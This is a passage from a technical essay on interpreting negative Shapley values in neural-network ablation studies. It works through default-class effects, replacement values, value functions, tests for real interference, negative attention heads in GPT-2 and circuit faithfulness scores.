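| a and c | 100% | 0% | 100% | 66.7% |
| b and c | 80% | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| a, b and c | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Recall of A falls below 100% only when a is missing and b or c is present. Without a, B's logit of 2 exceeds A's bias of 1 on the A inputs where b misfires.

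With recall of A as the value function, the six orders of restoring the units give these marginal contributions:

| Order of restoring | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| b, c, a | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| c, b, a | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Restoring unit b before a lowers recall of A by 10 points. This happens in half the orders, and restoring b has no effect on recall of A in the others, so its Shapley value is −0.05. Its leave-one-out score is 0, because ablating only b from the intact network leaves recall of A at 100%. An engineer who pruned b because of its negative Shapley value would therefore gain nothing on A, and the network would misclassify every B input.

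The positive score of a is just as easy to misread. It measures how many errors by b and c the unit corrects, not how well it detects A. Unit a detects A perfectly but scores only 0.10 on A, while b scores 1 on B. If b and c never misfired, a would score 0, because the default answer would be right on every A input with or without a. If b and c each misfire on a share p of A inputs, with no overlap, a scores p, and b and c each score −p/2.

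On overall accuracy, the Shapley values are 0.033 for a and 0.317 each for b and c. Accuracy here is the average of the three recalls, so each unit's score is the average of its scores on the three classes. For b that is (−0.05 + 1 + 0)/3, which is positive despite the negative score on one class. The accuracy scores rank the units correctly for pruning, because removing a leaves the network 93.3% accurate, while removing b leaves it 66.7% accurate. But they would mislead someone looking for the unit that recognises A, because that unit, a, ranks last.

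### The sum rule for the default class

The three scores on A add up to zero because of efficiency. If r(k) is the intact network's recall of class k and r₀(k) is the fully ablated network's, then

sum of the units' Shapley values for recall of k = r(k) − r₀(k)

When the fully ablated network always answers D, r₀(D) is 1 and r₀(k) is 0 for every other class k. The scores on D then sum to r(D) − 1, which is zero or less, and the scores on any other class sum to r(k). For a digit classifier with 97% recall of every digit, the total is −0.03 on the default digit and 0.97 on each of the other nine.

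So unless the intact network gets every D input right, at least one unit must have a negative score on D. This is true however well the network is trained, and even if no single unit's removal would improve it. Sampling more orders doesn't change this, because the contributions within each order already add up to r(D) − 1.

With every unit removed, recall is 1 on the default class and 0 on every other class. Because recall can't go above 1 or below 0, the first unit restored can't make a positive contribution on the default class or a negative one on the others. Starting from the empty coalition therefore lowers scores on the default class and raises them on the others. Negative scores can still occur on the other classes, because restoring a unit later in an order can lower recall, but the positive scores on each of those classes must outweigh the negative ones.

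The rule also gives r₀(k) as the intact recall minus the sum of the scores, so a researcher who has kept the scores can find the default class without running the network again. In the three-unit network, r₀ is 1 − 0 = 1 for A and 1 − 1 = 0 for B and C, so A is the default class.

This requires the software to have measured the fully ablated network. msapy, a Python package for multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis that Kayson Fakhar and Shrey Dixit released in 2021, includes this empty coalition. In its four-unit example, it calls the user's value function once with all four units listed for ablation. The package's documentation page *Get shapley table* describes the last unit left in an order as contributing its value "alone", with nothing subtracted, but the code below that description does subtract the value of the empty coalition. The page also shows a value function that returns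 0.0 for a fully ablated system without computing anything. That is reasonable for the example, which measures how efficiently a graph connects its nodes, but a user who copied the pattern for recall would get the wrong scores on the default class.

### Assuming a score for the empty network

Assuming a value for the fully ablated network's recall, instead of measuring it, can remove correct negative scores and create spurious ones. The table shows the three-unit network's scores when that recall is measured, assumed to be at chance, and assumed to be zero. The other seven coalitions keep their measured values.

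| Recall of the fully ablated network | Scores on A (a, b, c) | Scores on B (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| Measured: 1 on A, 0 on B | 0.10, −0.05, −0.05 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Assumed: 1/3 on each class | 0.32, 0.17, 0.17 | −0.11, 0.89, −0.11 |
| Assumed: 0 on each class | 0.43, 0.28, 0.28 | 0, 1, 0 |

Assuming that the model performs at chance with every unit removed makes units b and c look helpful on A inputs. It also makes units a and c look harmful on B inputs, although neither ever fires on them.

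The same assumption is harmless for overall accuracy when the classes are balanced. *Efficiently classifying shocks in complex systems requires dormant reporters* (2026) calculates Shapley values for a panel of "reporters", the members of a system whose readings a classifier uses to identify a shock. It gives the exact sum rule, in which the values add up to the full panel's accuracy minus the empty panel's, and assigns the empty panel chance accuracy. If the study broke accuracy down by type of shock, however, the researchers would have to decide whether a classifier with no reporters guesses evenly among the types or always gives the same answer, because the choice would affect the results.

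### Other replacement values

Mean ablation gives the three-unit network the same scores as zero ablation. Unit a fires on a third of all inputs, so its mean contribution to A's logit is about 0.67. Units b and c each fire on 11 inputs in 30, counting the misfires, so each has a mean contribution of about 0.73. The fully ablated network's logits are therefore 1.67, 0.73 and 0.73, and it still classifies every input as A.

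The other coalitions also give the same answers as before. For example, with only b intact, a misfire still puts B's logit at 2, above A's 1.67. With a and c intact, a B input gives A a logit of 1 and B a logit of 0.73, so the network still wrongly answers A. The means change every margin but reverse none. A stronger bias or a more frequent misfire could reverse one, so mean ablation does not preserve the answers in general.

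Copying all ablated values from one randomly chosen input does change the scores. The fully ablated network then outputs that input's class, so its recall of A is 1/3. Recall is 63.3% with only b or only c intact, 86.7% with both intact, and 100% whenever a is intact.

| Replacement | a on A | b on A | c on A | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
| Values from one random input | 0.389 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.667 |

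Unit b's score on class A, which used to be negative, is now positive because of the 90% of A inputs on which b doesn't fire. When b is ablated on one of these inputs and the donor is a B input, the borrowed value raises B's logit to 2, and the network answers B unless a is intact. Restoring b removes that false signal, which raises recall of A from 33.3% to 63.3% when no other unit is intact.

The misfires do the same harm as before. For example, when c is intact and a is ablated, b makes the network answer B on the A inputs where it misfires, if the donor isn't an A input. But keeping b intact also prevents false signals from the donor, and this benefit outweighs the harm. A negative score under zero ablation can thus become positive under resample ablation with no change to the network, the test set or the definition of recall.

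### Other value functions

Recall depends only on whether the correct class has the largest logit. The next table again uses zero ablation and scores the same three units with six value functions. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives A, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. A's lead is its logit minus the larger of the other two logits.

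| Value function | v(∅) | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of A | 1 | 0.100 | −0.050 | −0.050 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.333 | 0.033 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.667 |
| Precision on A | 0.333 | 0.009 | 0.329 | 0.329 | 0.667 |
| Log-probability of A, on A inputs | −0.551 | 0.517 | −0.056 | −0.056 | 0.406 |
| A's lead, on A inputs | 1 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| A's logit, on A inputs | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

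The contributions reverse when we measure precision on A instead of recall. The fully ablated network labels every input A, so its precision on A is only one third. Unit b raises that precision by moving B inputs to their own class, and unit c does the same for C inputs. Unit a gets almost no credit because it fires only on A inputs, so it can't stop the network from labeling B or C inputs as A.

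Precision is also undefined for a class that the network never predicts, and under full ablation the network predicts only one class. *MSA on PyTorch Network trained on MNIST* adds a millionth to the denominator, so the other classes get a precision of 0 instead of an error. If the notebook's classifier has an intact precision of about 96% on each digit, the scores should add up to about 0.86 on the default digit and about 0.96 on the others. No digit stands out the way the default digit would with recall, so the order of two arguments in a function call can change the results considerably.

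The size of A's lead explains why b's effect on recall differs so much between the intact network and damaged ones. Each misfire by b reduces the lead by 2. If a is intact, the lead falls from 3 to 1 and the network still answers A. If a is ablated, the lead falls from 1 to −1 and the network answers B. Averaged over all A inputs, b reduces the lead by 0.2 regardless of which other units are intact, so its leave-one-out score is also −0.2.

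Log-probability gives a similar result. Ablating b in the intact network raises the average log-probability of A by 0.025 nats but doesn't change recall. So in this network, b's negative score reflects a real but small effect on confidence in the correct answer, and no effect on the answers themselves.

The scores for log-probability can add up to more than zero, because the fully ablated network gives A a probability of only 58%, which leaves room for improvement. The amount of room depends on how confident the network is in its default answer. If different replacement values raised this probability to 99%, the sum would fall to about −0.14, because the intact network is less confident than that on average. On the full test set, unit a also receives a larger share of the total credit under log-loss (19%) than under accuracy (5%).

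A's logit alone doesn't reflect the effects of b and c, which change only the logits of B and C. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses this kind of value function for image classifiers, with pixels as the players. It fixes one class for all coalitions, whatever the classifier predicts for the masked image, and notes that the same pixel can contribute differently depending on the class. For the A inputs here, b contributes 0 to A's logit and 0.2 to B's, so only comparing the two logits shows that b favors a wrong answer over the correct one.

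*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) deals with this problem in four-option questions. Activation patching copies a component's activation from one run of a model into another. Some components support the correct answer by lowering the logits of the wrong ones, so the study measures how the correct answer's logit changes relative to the average of all four. It also records whether patching gives the correct answer the highest logit. The first measure tracks partial effects, as A's lead does in the three-unit network, and the second tracks the final choice, as recall does.

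Probabilities can hide negative effects even though they vary continuously. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how language models handle multiple-choice questions, points out that when a component pushes an answer's logit below average, the softmax can make this invisible, because an average logit and a low one may both give a probability near zero. For example, suppose one of four options has a logit 10 higher than each of the other three. Lowering one of those three logits by 3 reduces that option's probability from 0.000045 to 0.000002. The probability barely changes despite the clear drop in the logit because probability, like recall, can't fall below 0.

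The choice of value function also changes which parts of a real model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL while the model recalled facts, and used a ratio to compare how strongly the effects concentrated on the last token of the subject's name. With one way of corrupting the prompt, the ratio was 4.33 when measured by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With another, it was 1.74 and 0.77. These results don't involve a default class, because they come from single edits to a mostly intact model. But they show that changing the value function can alter a ranking even when the ablation stays the same.

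*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends continuous measures that are linear in the logits for exploration, because they give components partial credit. It recommends accuracy more for confirming a result, since whether the model gets the question right is often what matters. This advice works well for negative scores, because a logit difference can show that a unit favours the wrong class, and recall can show whether this ever changes an answer. Establishing real interference still requires further tests.

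### A game-playing network that stops acting

Fakhar and Hilgetag traced a negative score to a systematic wrong output in their Space Invaders network. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. It receives 12 numbers that summarise two frames of the game and chooses among six actions, each with its own output node. An evolutionary algorithm produced the wiring and the weights. Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated a connection by making it pass zero, and a neuron by cutting all its connections.

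Node 0 stands for "no action". Input node −4 drives it strongly, but node 0 also has a connection back to itself that suppresses its activity. In the intact network, this loop keeps node 0 from being selected, so the agent moves and shoots. When Fakhar and Hilgetag cut the loop alone, node 0 became overactive and the agent kept choosing to do nothing. This lowered the score more than cutting any other single connection did.

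Cutting only the connection from −4 to 0 made no particular difference, yet it was the only connection with a large negative Shapley value. It does harm only in networks that lack the loop. Cutting both connections restored normal play, because nothing then drove node 0 strongly enough for it to win. Ablating the whole of neuron 0 had little effect for the same reason, since it removes both the input and the loop.

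If we consider only these two connections and leave the rest of the network intact, the similarity to the three-unit classifier is clear. Let D be the number of points the agent loses by freezing.

| Connections intact | Result |
|---|---|
| Input and loop | Normal score |
| Input only | Normal score minus D |
| Loop only | Normal score |
| Neither | Normal score |

Restoring the input before the loop lowers the score by D points, and restoring it after the loop changes nothing, so the input's Shapley value is −D/2. Restoring the loop last raises the score by D points, and restoring it first changes nothing, so the loop's value is D/2. The values sum to zero because the agent scores the same with both connections as with neither. The input corresponds to b, and the loop, which gets credit only for preventing the input's harm, corresponds to a.

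The classifier's default answer comes from its output biases, while the agent freezes because an intact input drives a node that nothing suppresses. The agent's case therefore supports the general point that a fixed wrong output in damaged networks can produce negative scores, but it isn't evidence that a network with all 51 connections cut would also choose "no action".

The evidence for the mechanism is strong because Fakhar and Hilgetag recorded the nodes' activity during play and saw the competition directly, in addition to computing Shapley values. Node 4, one of the intact network's most frequent actions, depends on input −1, whose activity tends to fall when that of −4 rises. Without the loop, node 4's activity decayed and node 0 took over. The connection from −1 to 4 also had the next-highest Shapley value after the loop, as expected if it helps another action to win.

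Their general interpretation of negative scores fits this connection badly. They say that an element with a Shapley value of −80 on average prevents the network from gaining a further 23% in performance. As advice for improving the intact network, this would be wrong here, because removing the connection leaves the network's score about the same. In their discussion, they more accurately call the arrangement costly and suboptimal, because evolution could have removed the input but instead added a loop to cancel it.

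The percentage is also based on a score of zero for the fully ablated network, whose actual score Fakhar and Hilgetag don't report. But an agent that chose actions at random scored 148, and their network scored 175 when it received noise instead of the game. If the fully ablated network also scored 148, the units' contributions would add up to 337 − 148 = 189 points, and a unit with a Shapley value of 80 would account for 42% of that total.

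Their control experiment points to the same problem. They repeated the analysis on the network that received noise and expected no connection to contribute, because the network's score would stay at the same baseline throughout. They found no connection of considerable importance. Their expectation agrees with the exact sum rule, in which the baseline cancels, but their stated rule would require the 51 scores to add up to 175.

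### Negative scores on individual digits

The default-class explanation is plausible but untested for Dixit and colleagues' digit classifiers. In the networks trained without a penalty on large weights, some neurons helped on some digits and hurt on others, which Dixit and colleagues took as a sign that these networks had allocated their neurons suboptimally. They don't report how the networks classify each digit with every hidden neuron ablated, so we can't tell which digit was the default or how much of the negative total it explains.

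If accuracy on a digit means recall, the sum rule applies, and the neurons' scores on each network's default digit must add up to zero or less. For a layer of 200 neurons with 97% recall of every digit, the average score would be −0.00015 on the default digit and 0.00485 on each of the others. Individual scores could be much more negative if positive scores nearly offset them. If the calculation instead followed the package's notebook and produced precision, the scores on the default digit would have a positive total, and the rule would explain none of the negative scores.

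The contrast between the two kinds of training somewhat supports Dixit and colleagues' interpretation. Networks trained with the penalty also have a default digit, so having one can't explain why the training method made a difference. But the penalty might still change how negative scores appear, by altering the output biases or how often neurons fire on the wrong digits. For instance, in a penalised network where most neurons make no difference, the negative total on the default digit would come from the few that do.

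The distribution of the negative scores would help separate the explanations. If they were concentrated on one digit in each network, and that digit changed after retraining from a different random start, the default class would be the likely cause. If they were spread over many digits, the sum rule could account for only one of them, and the others would need a different explanation, such as neurons that really interfere with each other or partly ablated networks that favour different digits at different stages. Adding up the existing scores for each digit and comparing the total with the intact network's recall would be enough to identify the default.

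## Deciding whether a negative score shows real interference

A unit interferes with a network if removing it from the intact network improves performance. A negative Shapley value doesn't establish this, because it also averages in the unit's effect on networks that are already damaged. Unit b in the three-unit network has a negative score on class A, and so does the "no action" input in the Space Invaders network on its own task, but removing either one from its intact network doesn't improve performance. A researcher who finds a negative score can run five tests to learn what it means, starting with the most direct.

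### Ablate the unit alone

The researcher ablates only the unit in question and measures v again. If performance rises, the unit harms the intact network, at least for this value function and replacement. If performance doesn't change, as with b on class A, the unit probably does harm only when other units are missing. If performance falls, the unit helps the intact network, and pruning it because of its score would be a mistake.

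This test needs inputs that weren't used for scoring. The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be low partly by chance, and removing that unit would look beneficial on the same data for the same reason. To avoid this, Ghorbani and Zou split 50,000 ImageNet images in half, using one half for scoring and the other for testing. Testing many units creates a similar problem even on new data. If 256 units have no effect and each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, about six will pass.

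The researcher should also compare the two networks input by input. Suppose ablating a unit changes 40 of 1,000 answers, 25 from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. Accuracy rises by one point. The standard error of that difference is about √40/1,000, or 0.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.2 points and the gain could be due to chance. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would make the interval more than three times as wide at an accuracy of 65%, because it would ignore that 960 answers stayed the same.

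Dixit and colleagues ran a version of this test on Mixtral. They scored its 256 experts on addition, subtraction and multiplication, using 30 problems of each, and removed the lowest-scoring expert. Accuracy on GSM8K word problems rose slightly from about 65%. Because the scores came from other problems, selection on the test data can't explain the gain. But they give no confidence interval, and a slight rise could easily be noise. They attribute the gain to the router sometimes picking this expert when another would do better. They could check this by comparing problems where the router often picks the expert with problems where it rarely does.

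This test can miss real interference when harmful units are redundant. Suppose two harmful units each add 2 to the logit of a wrong class, and the correct class leads by 1 when both are removed. Either unit alone makes the network answer wrongly, so removing one doesn't help, and both leave-one-out scores are 0. Removing both corrects the answer. The Shapley values are −1/2 each, so they do show the interference.

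### When later layers compensate

In language models, ablating one component also changes what later components do. Researchers call this self-repair when the changes make up for the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for individual attention heads. They began with a head's direct effect, which is the amount that its output adds to the correct token's logit without passing through any later layer. They then replaced the output with one from unrelated text and calculated

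self-repair = change in the correct logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and the borrowed output that replaces its own output has none. Without self-repair, the logit would fall by 0.5. If it falls by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda ran this experiment on a million tokens with Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, and found partial self-repair for many heads. The amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the direct effect. If self-repair were 0.7 in the example, ablating the head would raise the correct logit by 0.2, so the head would get a negative leave-one-out score even though its own output favours the correct token.

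The ablation result still correctly predicts what happens when someone removes the head, but it is a misleading description of what the head does. To find out whether the head itself pushes towards a wrong answer, a researcher also needs to measure its direct effect. Averaging over many tokens helps too, because large overcorrections on single tokens can cancel out. On average, ablating the self-repaired heads still slightly reduced Pythia-1B's performance.

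### Split the score by coalition size

A Shapley value combines a unit's effect in nearly empty networks with its effect in nearly intact ones. To separate them, let mₛ(i) be the average marginal contribution of unit i over all coalitions of s other units. In a random order, unit i is equally likely to return at any of the n positions, so

φ(i) = [ m₀(i) + m₁(i) + … + mₙ₋₁(i) ] / n

The last term is the leave-one-out score. For recall of class A in the three-unit network, the terms are:

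| Other units intact | Unit a | Unit b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Unit b does the most harm when both other units are missing and none when both are present, so its negative score comes entirely from damaged networks. If b still did harm in the last row, it would interfere in the intact network too. The first row is weak evidence of interference, because restoring the first unit can't raise recall of the default class.

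A researcher who samples random orders can make this split without running the network again, as long as the software records how many units were intact at each step, but the individual terms will be noisy. Dixit and colleagues' 1,000 orders give each of the 256 experts only about four contributions per coalition size. Grouping the sizes into ten ranges would give each expert about 100 contributions per range, which is more useful. The truncated algorithm in *Neuron Shapley* doesn't measure small coalitions, so its scores can't show whether a unit does harm in them.

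Coalition size can also hide the real cause. In the Space Invaders network, the "no action" input does harm only if the suppressing loop, one of the 50 other connections, is missing. With s of them intact, the loop is missing with probability 1 − s/50. If nothing else affected the harm, the input's average contribution would be

mₛ = −D × (1 − s/50)

where D is again the number of points the agent loses by freezing. The harm would seem to fade gradually as the network recovers, although a single connection accounts for all of it. Splitting the contributions by whether the loop is intact would give −D without it and 0 with it. Dixit and colleagues point out that multi-perturbation analysis can measure such interactions between pairs of units, though they leave this for later work.

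The two redundant harmful units are harder to distinguish from b. Each lowers v from 1 to 0 when it returns first and changes nothing when it returns second, so m₀ is −1 and m₁ is 0. Unit b's terms have the same pattern, with harm in the empty network and none in the intact one. Only joint removal separates the cases, because removing both harmful units would correct the network, while removing b wouldn't improve recall of A as long as a is present.

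### Repeat with another replacement

If a unit's score changes sign when the replacement values change, the score depends on the reference as much as on the unit. Unit b's score on class A, for example, rises from −0.05 to 0.139 when the ablated values are replaced with those from a random input. A score that stays negative with both a constant and values from another input is better evidence of interference. A score that stays negative with both zero and the mean is weaker evidence, because both constants often leave the network with the same default class.

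Agreement among all replacements can still be misleading in a transformer, because of the normalisation just before its output. This step divides the model's internal sum by a factor S that grows with the size of the sum. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the factor falls to S′ and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. For a head with no later layers to influence, Rushing and Nanda derive

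change in the correct logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.2 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.2, an increase of about 0.1. The head was raising the logit, but removing it amplified the other contributions by enough to outweigh the loss.

They observed such increases after zero ablation of a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a smaller model. For another head in that layer, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Zero ablation amplified the remaining logits on all of these tokens, mean ablation on 98.75%, and ablation with borrowed values on 90.66%. Changing the replacement therefore reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it. A better check is to hold S at its original value during the ablation and see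 whether the increase disappears.

### See which answer gains

The researcher next compares the confusion matrices with and without the unit. If ablating the unit from the intact network removes many of the false positives for one wrong class, the unit was causing that confusion. For example, a neuron might have a negative score on the digit 4 because it makes the network classify some 4s as 9s. Removing it would move those images from the 9 column back to the 4 column.

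Default classes leave a different pattern. Many units have negative scores on the same class, and each one draws some of that class's inputs towards the class it normally supports, but only in damaged networks. For example, units b and c both do this to A inputs when unit a is missing. A researcher who looked only at damaged networks would see a clear confusion between A and B and might mistake it for a fault in the intact network.

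When the answers don't change, the logits can still show the direction of a unit's effect. On A inputs, for example, b raises only B's logit. A unit that lowers the correct logit without raising any particular wrong one has a different effect, such as reducing the network's confidence. With two classes, the confusion matrix can't distinguish a specific confusion from a general loss of confidence, because every error goes to the same wrong class.

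### Remove the negative units together

In the last test, the researcher ablates all units with negative scores at once. If these units really interfere, performance should rise, even if ablating them one at a time changed nothing. The two redundant harmful units pass this test. Units b and c fail it, because removing both leaves recall of A unchanged at 100% and lowers overall accuracy from 100% to 33.3%.

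Ghorbani and Zou ran this test on their gender classifier for faces, removing the filters with the most negative Neuron Shapley scores on the balanced PPB dataset. Accuracy on PPB rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, and accuracy on black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. Accuracy on the original celebrity photographs fell slightly. When they ranked filters by neuron conductance instead, accuracy on PPB reached 88.7%, and they had to remove 105 filters, many more than with Neuron Shapley.

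These filters did lower accuracy on PPB, but removing them also moved the classifier's answers from "man" towards "woman", which may be a simpler explanation for the gain. Ghorbani and Zou describe PPB as having equal numbers of black women, white women, black men and white men, so an overall gain of 6.8 points means that the changes in the four groups add up to 27.2 points. Black women alone gained 27.2. White women also improved substantially, so the two groups of men must together have lost about as much as white women gained. An engineer might get much of the overall gain by adjusting the output bias, and comparing the two methods would show how much harm the filters do beyond tilting the answers. Selection may also have inflated the gain, since the main text describes a held-out half for ImageNet but none for PPB.

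A second experiment shows that such a gain can be narrow. Ghorbani and Zou scored the filters of Inception-v3 by how much they helped an attacker who alters images to cause a chosen misclassification. Removing the 16 most helpful filters cut the attacker's success from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. But attackers could still fool the modified network by designing new alterations for it.

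In Mixtral, removing the lowest-scoring expert alone had seemed to help, but when Dixit and colleagues removed the lowest five together, accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 4%. Removing the lowest 70 reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert.

Dixit and colleagues conclude that some low-scoring experts may hinder the model while others support it. Redundancy could produce this result. Experts that can replace each other each get a low score because they share the credit for one function, but removing all of them removes the function. The change of task could also explain it, since an expert that does little for seven-digit addition may still help the model read a word problem. They don't say how many of the five experts had negative scores, so the result is better evidence against pruning experts by rank than against treating negative scores as interference.

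Removing the units together measures only their combined effect, so a large gain from removing one harmful unit can hide losses from removing others, and a large loss can hide gains. Removing them one at a time, starting with the most negative, and measuring performance on held-out data after each step would show where the gains stop. The order matters if the units interact, so more than one order is worth trying.

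### Attention heads that oppose the correct answer

Some units do oppose the correct output of an intact network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found two such attention heads in GPT-2 small while studying the indirect-object task. They measured the correct name's logit minus the other name's, which averages 3.56 in the intact model. For each head, they replaced only its direct contribution to the logits, using its output on a prompt with three unrelated names, and kept the other heads' outputs unchanged.

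Substituting the outputs of three heads greatly reduced the correct name's lead. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers because they find the correct name earlier in the sentence and copy it to the output. The same substitution increased the lead for heads 10.7 and 11.10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11). These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they find.

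An appendix reports the effect of removing the two negative heads from a group of 26 heads that performs most of the task, with all heads outside the group set to their means.

| Negative heads removed | Lead of the correct name |
|---|---|
| None | 2.62 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

The main text implies a lead of about 3.10 for the complete group instead of 2.62, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With either figure, removing one head raises the lead more when the other is already gone. Removing head 10.7 adds 0.94 if 11.10 is missing, but only 0.65 if 11.10 is present, or 0.17 if the starting lead is 3.10. A single ablation therefore understates how strongly these heads oppose the correct name.

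A head's effect can change sign when the name movers are missing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three, the correct name's lead fell by only 5%. Other heads took over the copying, 11.10 reduced the lead less, and 10.7 began to increase it. A Shapley value for 10.7 would average these positive contributions in damaged networks with the negative ones in the intact network, so it could be close to zero even though the head has a clear negative role.

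In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain much of this behaviour by showing that head 10.7 mainly corrects naive copying. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again because the word is already in the text. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the indirect-object task, the copied name is the right answer, but the head still lowers the name's logit.

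They supported this account with the head's weights and with its behaviour on ordinary web text. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. They also ablated everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect. Copy suppression alone preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

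Copy suppression also explains why the two negative heads hide each other's effects. Head 10.7 normally lowers the copied token's logit before 11.10 acts, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress that token more strongly. Removing the name movers leaves both heads with less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair after that removal to these two heads.

### Why a unit that lowers the score can still be useful

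Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, which would protect it from cross-entropy's heavy penalty for confident mistakes. For example, suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 90% of the time. It gives its chosen answer a probability of 99% without a particular head and 90% with it.

| | Without the head | With the head |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
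| Loss when the model is right | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Loss when the model is wrong | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Average loss | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The head lowers the probability of the correct answer on nine out of ten inputs, yet it reduces the average loss by almost a third. If the test contained only inputs that the model gets right, the head would look harmful on every one. The indirect-object task is close to such a test, because GPT-2 small prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time.

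McDougall and colleagues found evidence that most heads make the model's predictions more concentrated and increase its overconfidence, while 10.7 and the other negative heads do the opposite. (One sentence in the appendix reverses the direction for 10.7, which contradicts the graph beside it.) On web text, 10.7 reduces the model's average loss even though it harms almost as many completions as it improves. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, so a negative score on a selected group of inputs is weak evidence that a head is harmful overall.

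The head may have developed to suppress naive copying, with better calibration as a side effect. McDougall and colleagues don't claim that it developed to reduce overconfidence. The decision to remove it should depend less on why it developed than on how removing it affects results on a broad sample of text. An engineer should check cross-entropy on that sample as well as accuracy, because accuracy in the example above is the same with and without the head.

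### Fitting a switch to every head

*Causal Head Gating* (2025) looks for interfering heads by optimisation instead of averaging over coalitions. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the gates to improve performance on a task, while the model's weights stay fixed. It compares two sets of gates. A penalty on closed gates produces G⁺, and a penalty on open gates produces G⁻.

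| Type of head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Score for this type | Expected effect of ablation on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | G⁻ | Decrease |
| Interfering | Low | Low | 1 − G⁺ | Increase |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) | None |

A head counts as interfering if its gate closes even though the penalty favours keeping it open, and as irrelevant if its gate follows the penalty. The optimisation adjusts all gates together, so it can close the gates of two redundant harmful heads at once, a case that ablating heads one at a time misses.

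The result still depends on the strength of the penalty and on the data. On A inputs in the three-unit network, removing b improves the log-probability of the correct class by only 0.025 nats. A larger penalty would keep b's gate open, while a smaller one would let it close and make b look like an interfering unit. With B inputs in the data, b's gate should stay open under either penalty if both are mild. Closing a gate amounts to zero ablation, so the change in normalisation can make a useful head look harmful here too.

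*Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same gates to correct overconfident errors, and treats a head as likely harmful if it stays suppressed despite the pressure to keep it. Head 10.7 shows why the choice of data matters. Its gate would probably close if the gates were fitted only on indirect-object prompts, because the head lowers the logit of the correct name. But on ordinary text, the head reduces both the average loss and the model's overconfidence, so switching it off could make confident errors more frequent.

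## Judging a language-model circuit against the fully ablated model

A circuit is a set of units that, according to the researcher who proposes it, is enough for a network to perform a particular task. The usual test keeps those units intact, ablates all the others and measures how much of the performance remains. Researchers call the result the circuit's faithfulness. A circuit C is therefore a coalition, and the test measures its value. Studies of language models usually write m for the value function and M for the full model, and many of them use the normalised score

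faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is typically the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. A circuit scores 0 if it does only as well as the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. The denominator is the same total that Shapley values divide among the units.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs faithfulness with a second score, completeness. To compute completeness, it ablates the circuit, leaves everything else intact, and uses the result in place of m(C). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the original two-unit classifier, either unit alone gives the right answer, so each unit is a circuit with a faithfulness of 1 but also a completeness of 1, because the network can do without it.

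### One circuit, several references

Suppose the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit. If this difference is m(∅) = 0.5 for the fully ablated model, the circuit's faithfulness is (3 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.71. If m(∅) = −2, the faithfulness is (3 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.83. The table adds two more references and two more circuits. It holds each circuit's m(C) fixed to isolate the effect of the reference, although in practice a new replacement value changes m(C) too.

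| m(∅) | Circuit with m(C) = 3 | Circuit with m(C) = 5 | Circuit with m(C) = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.29 | −0.43 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| −2 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| −4 | 0.88 | 1.13 | 0.38 |

The first two circuits get closer to 1 as m(∅) falls, for a reason that is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

1 − faithfulness = (m(M) − m(C)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

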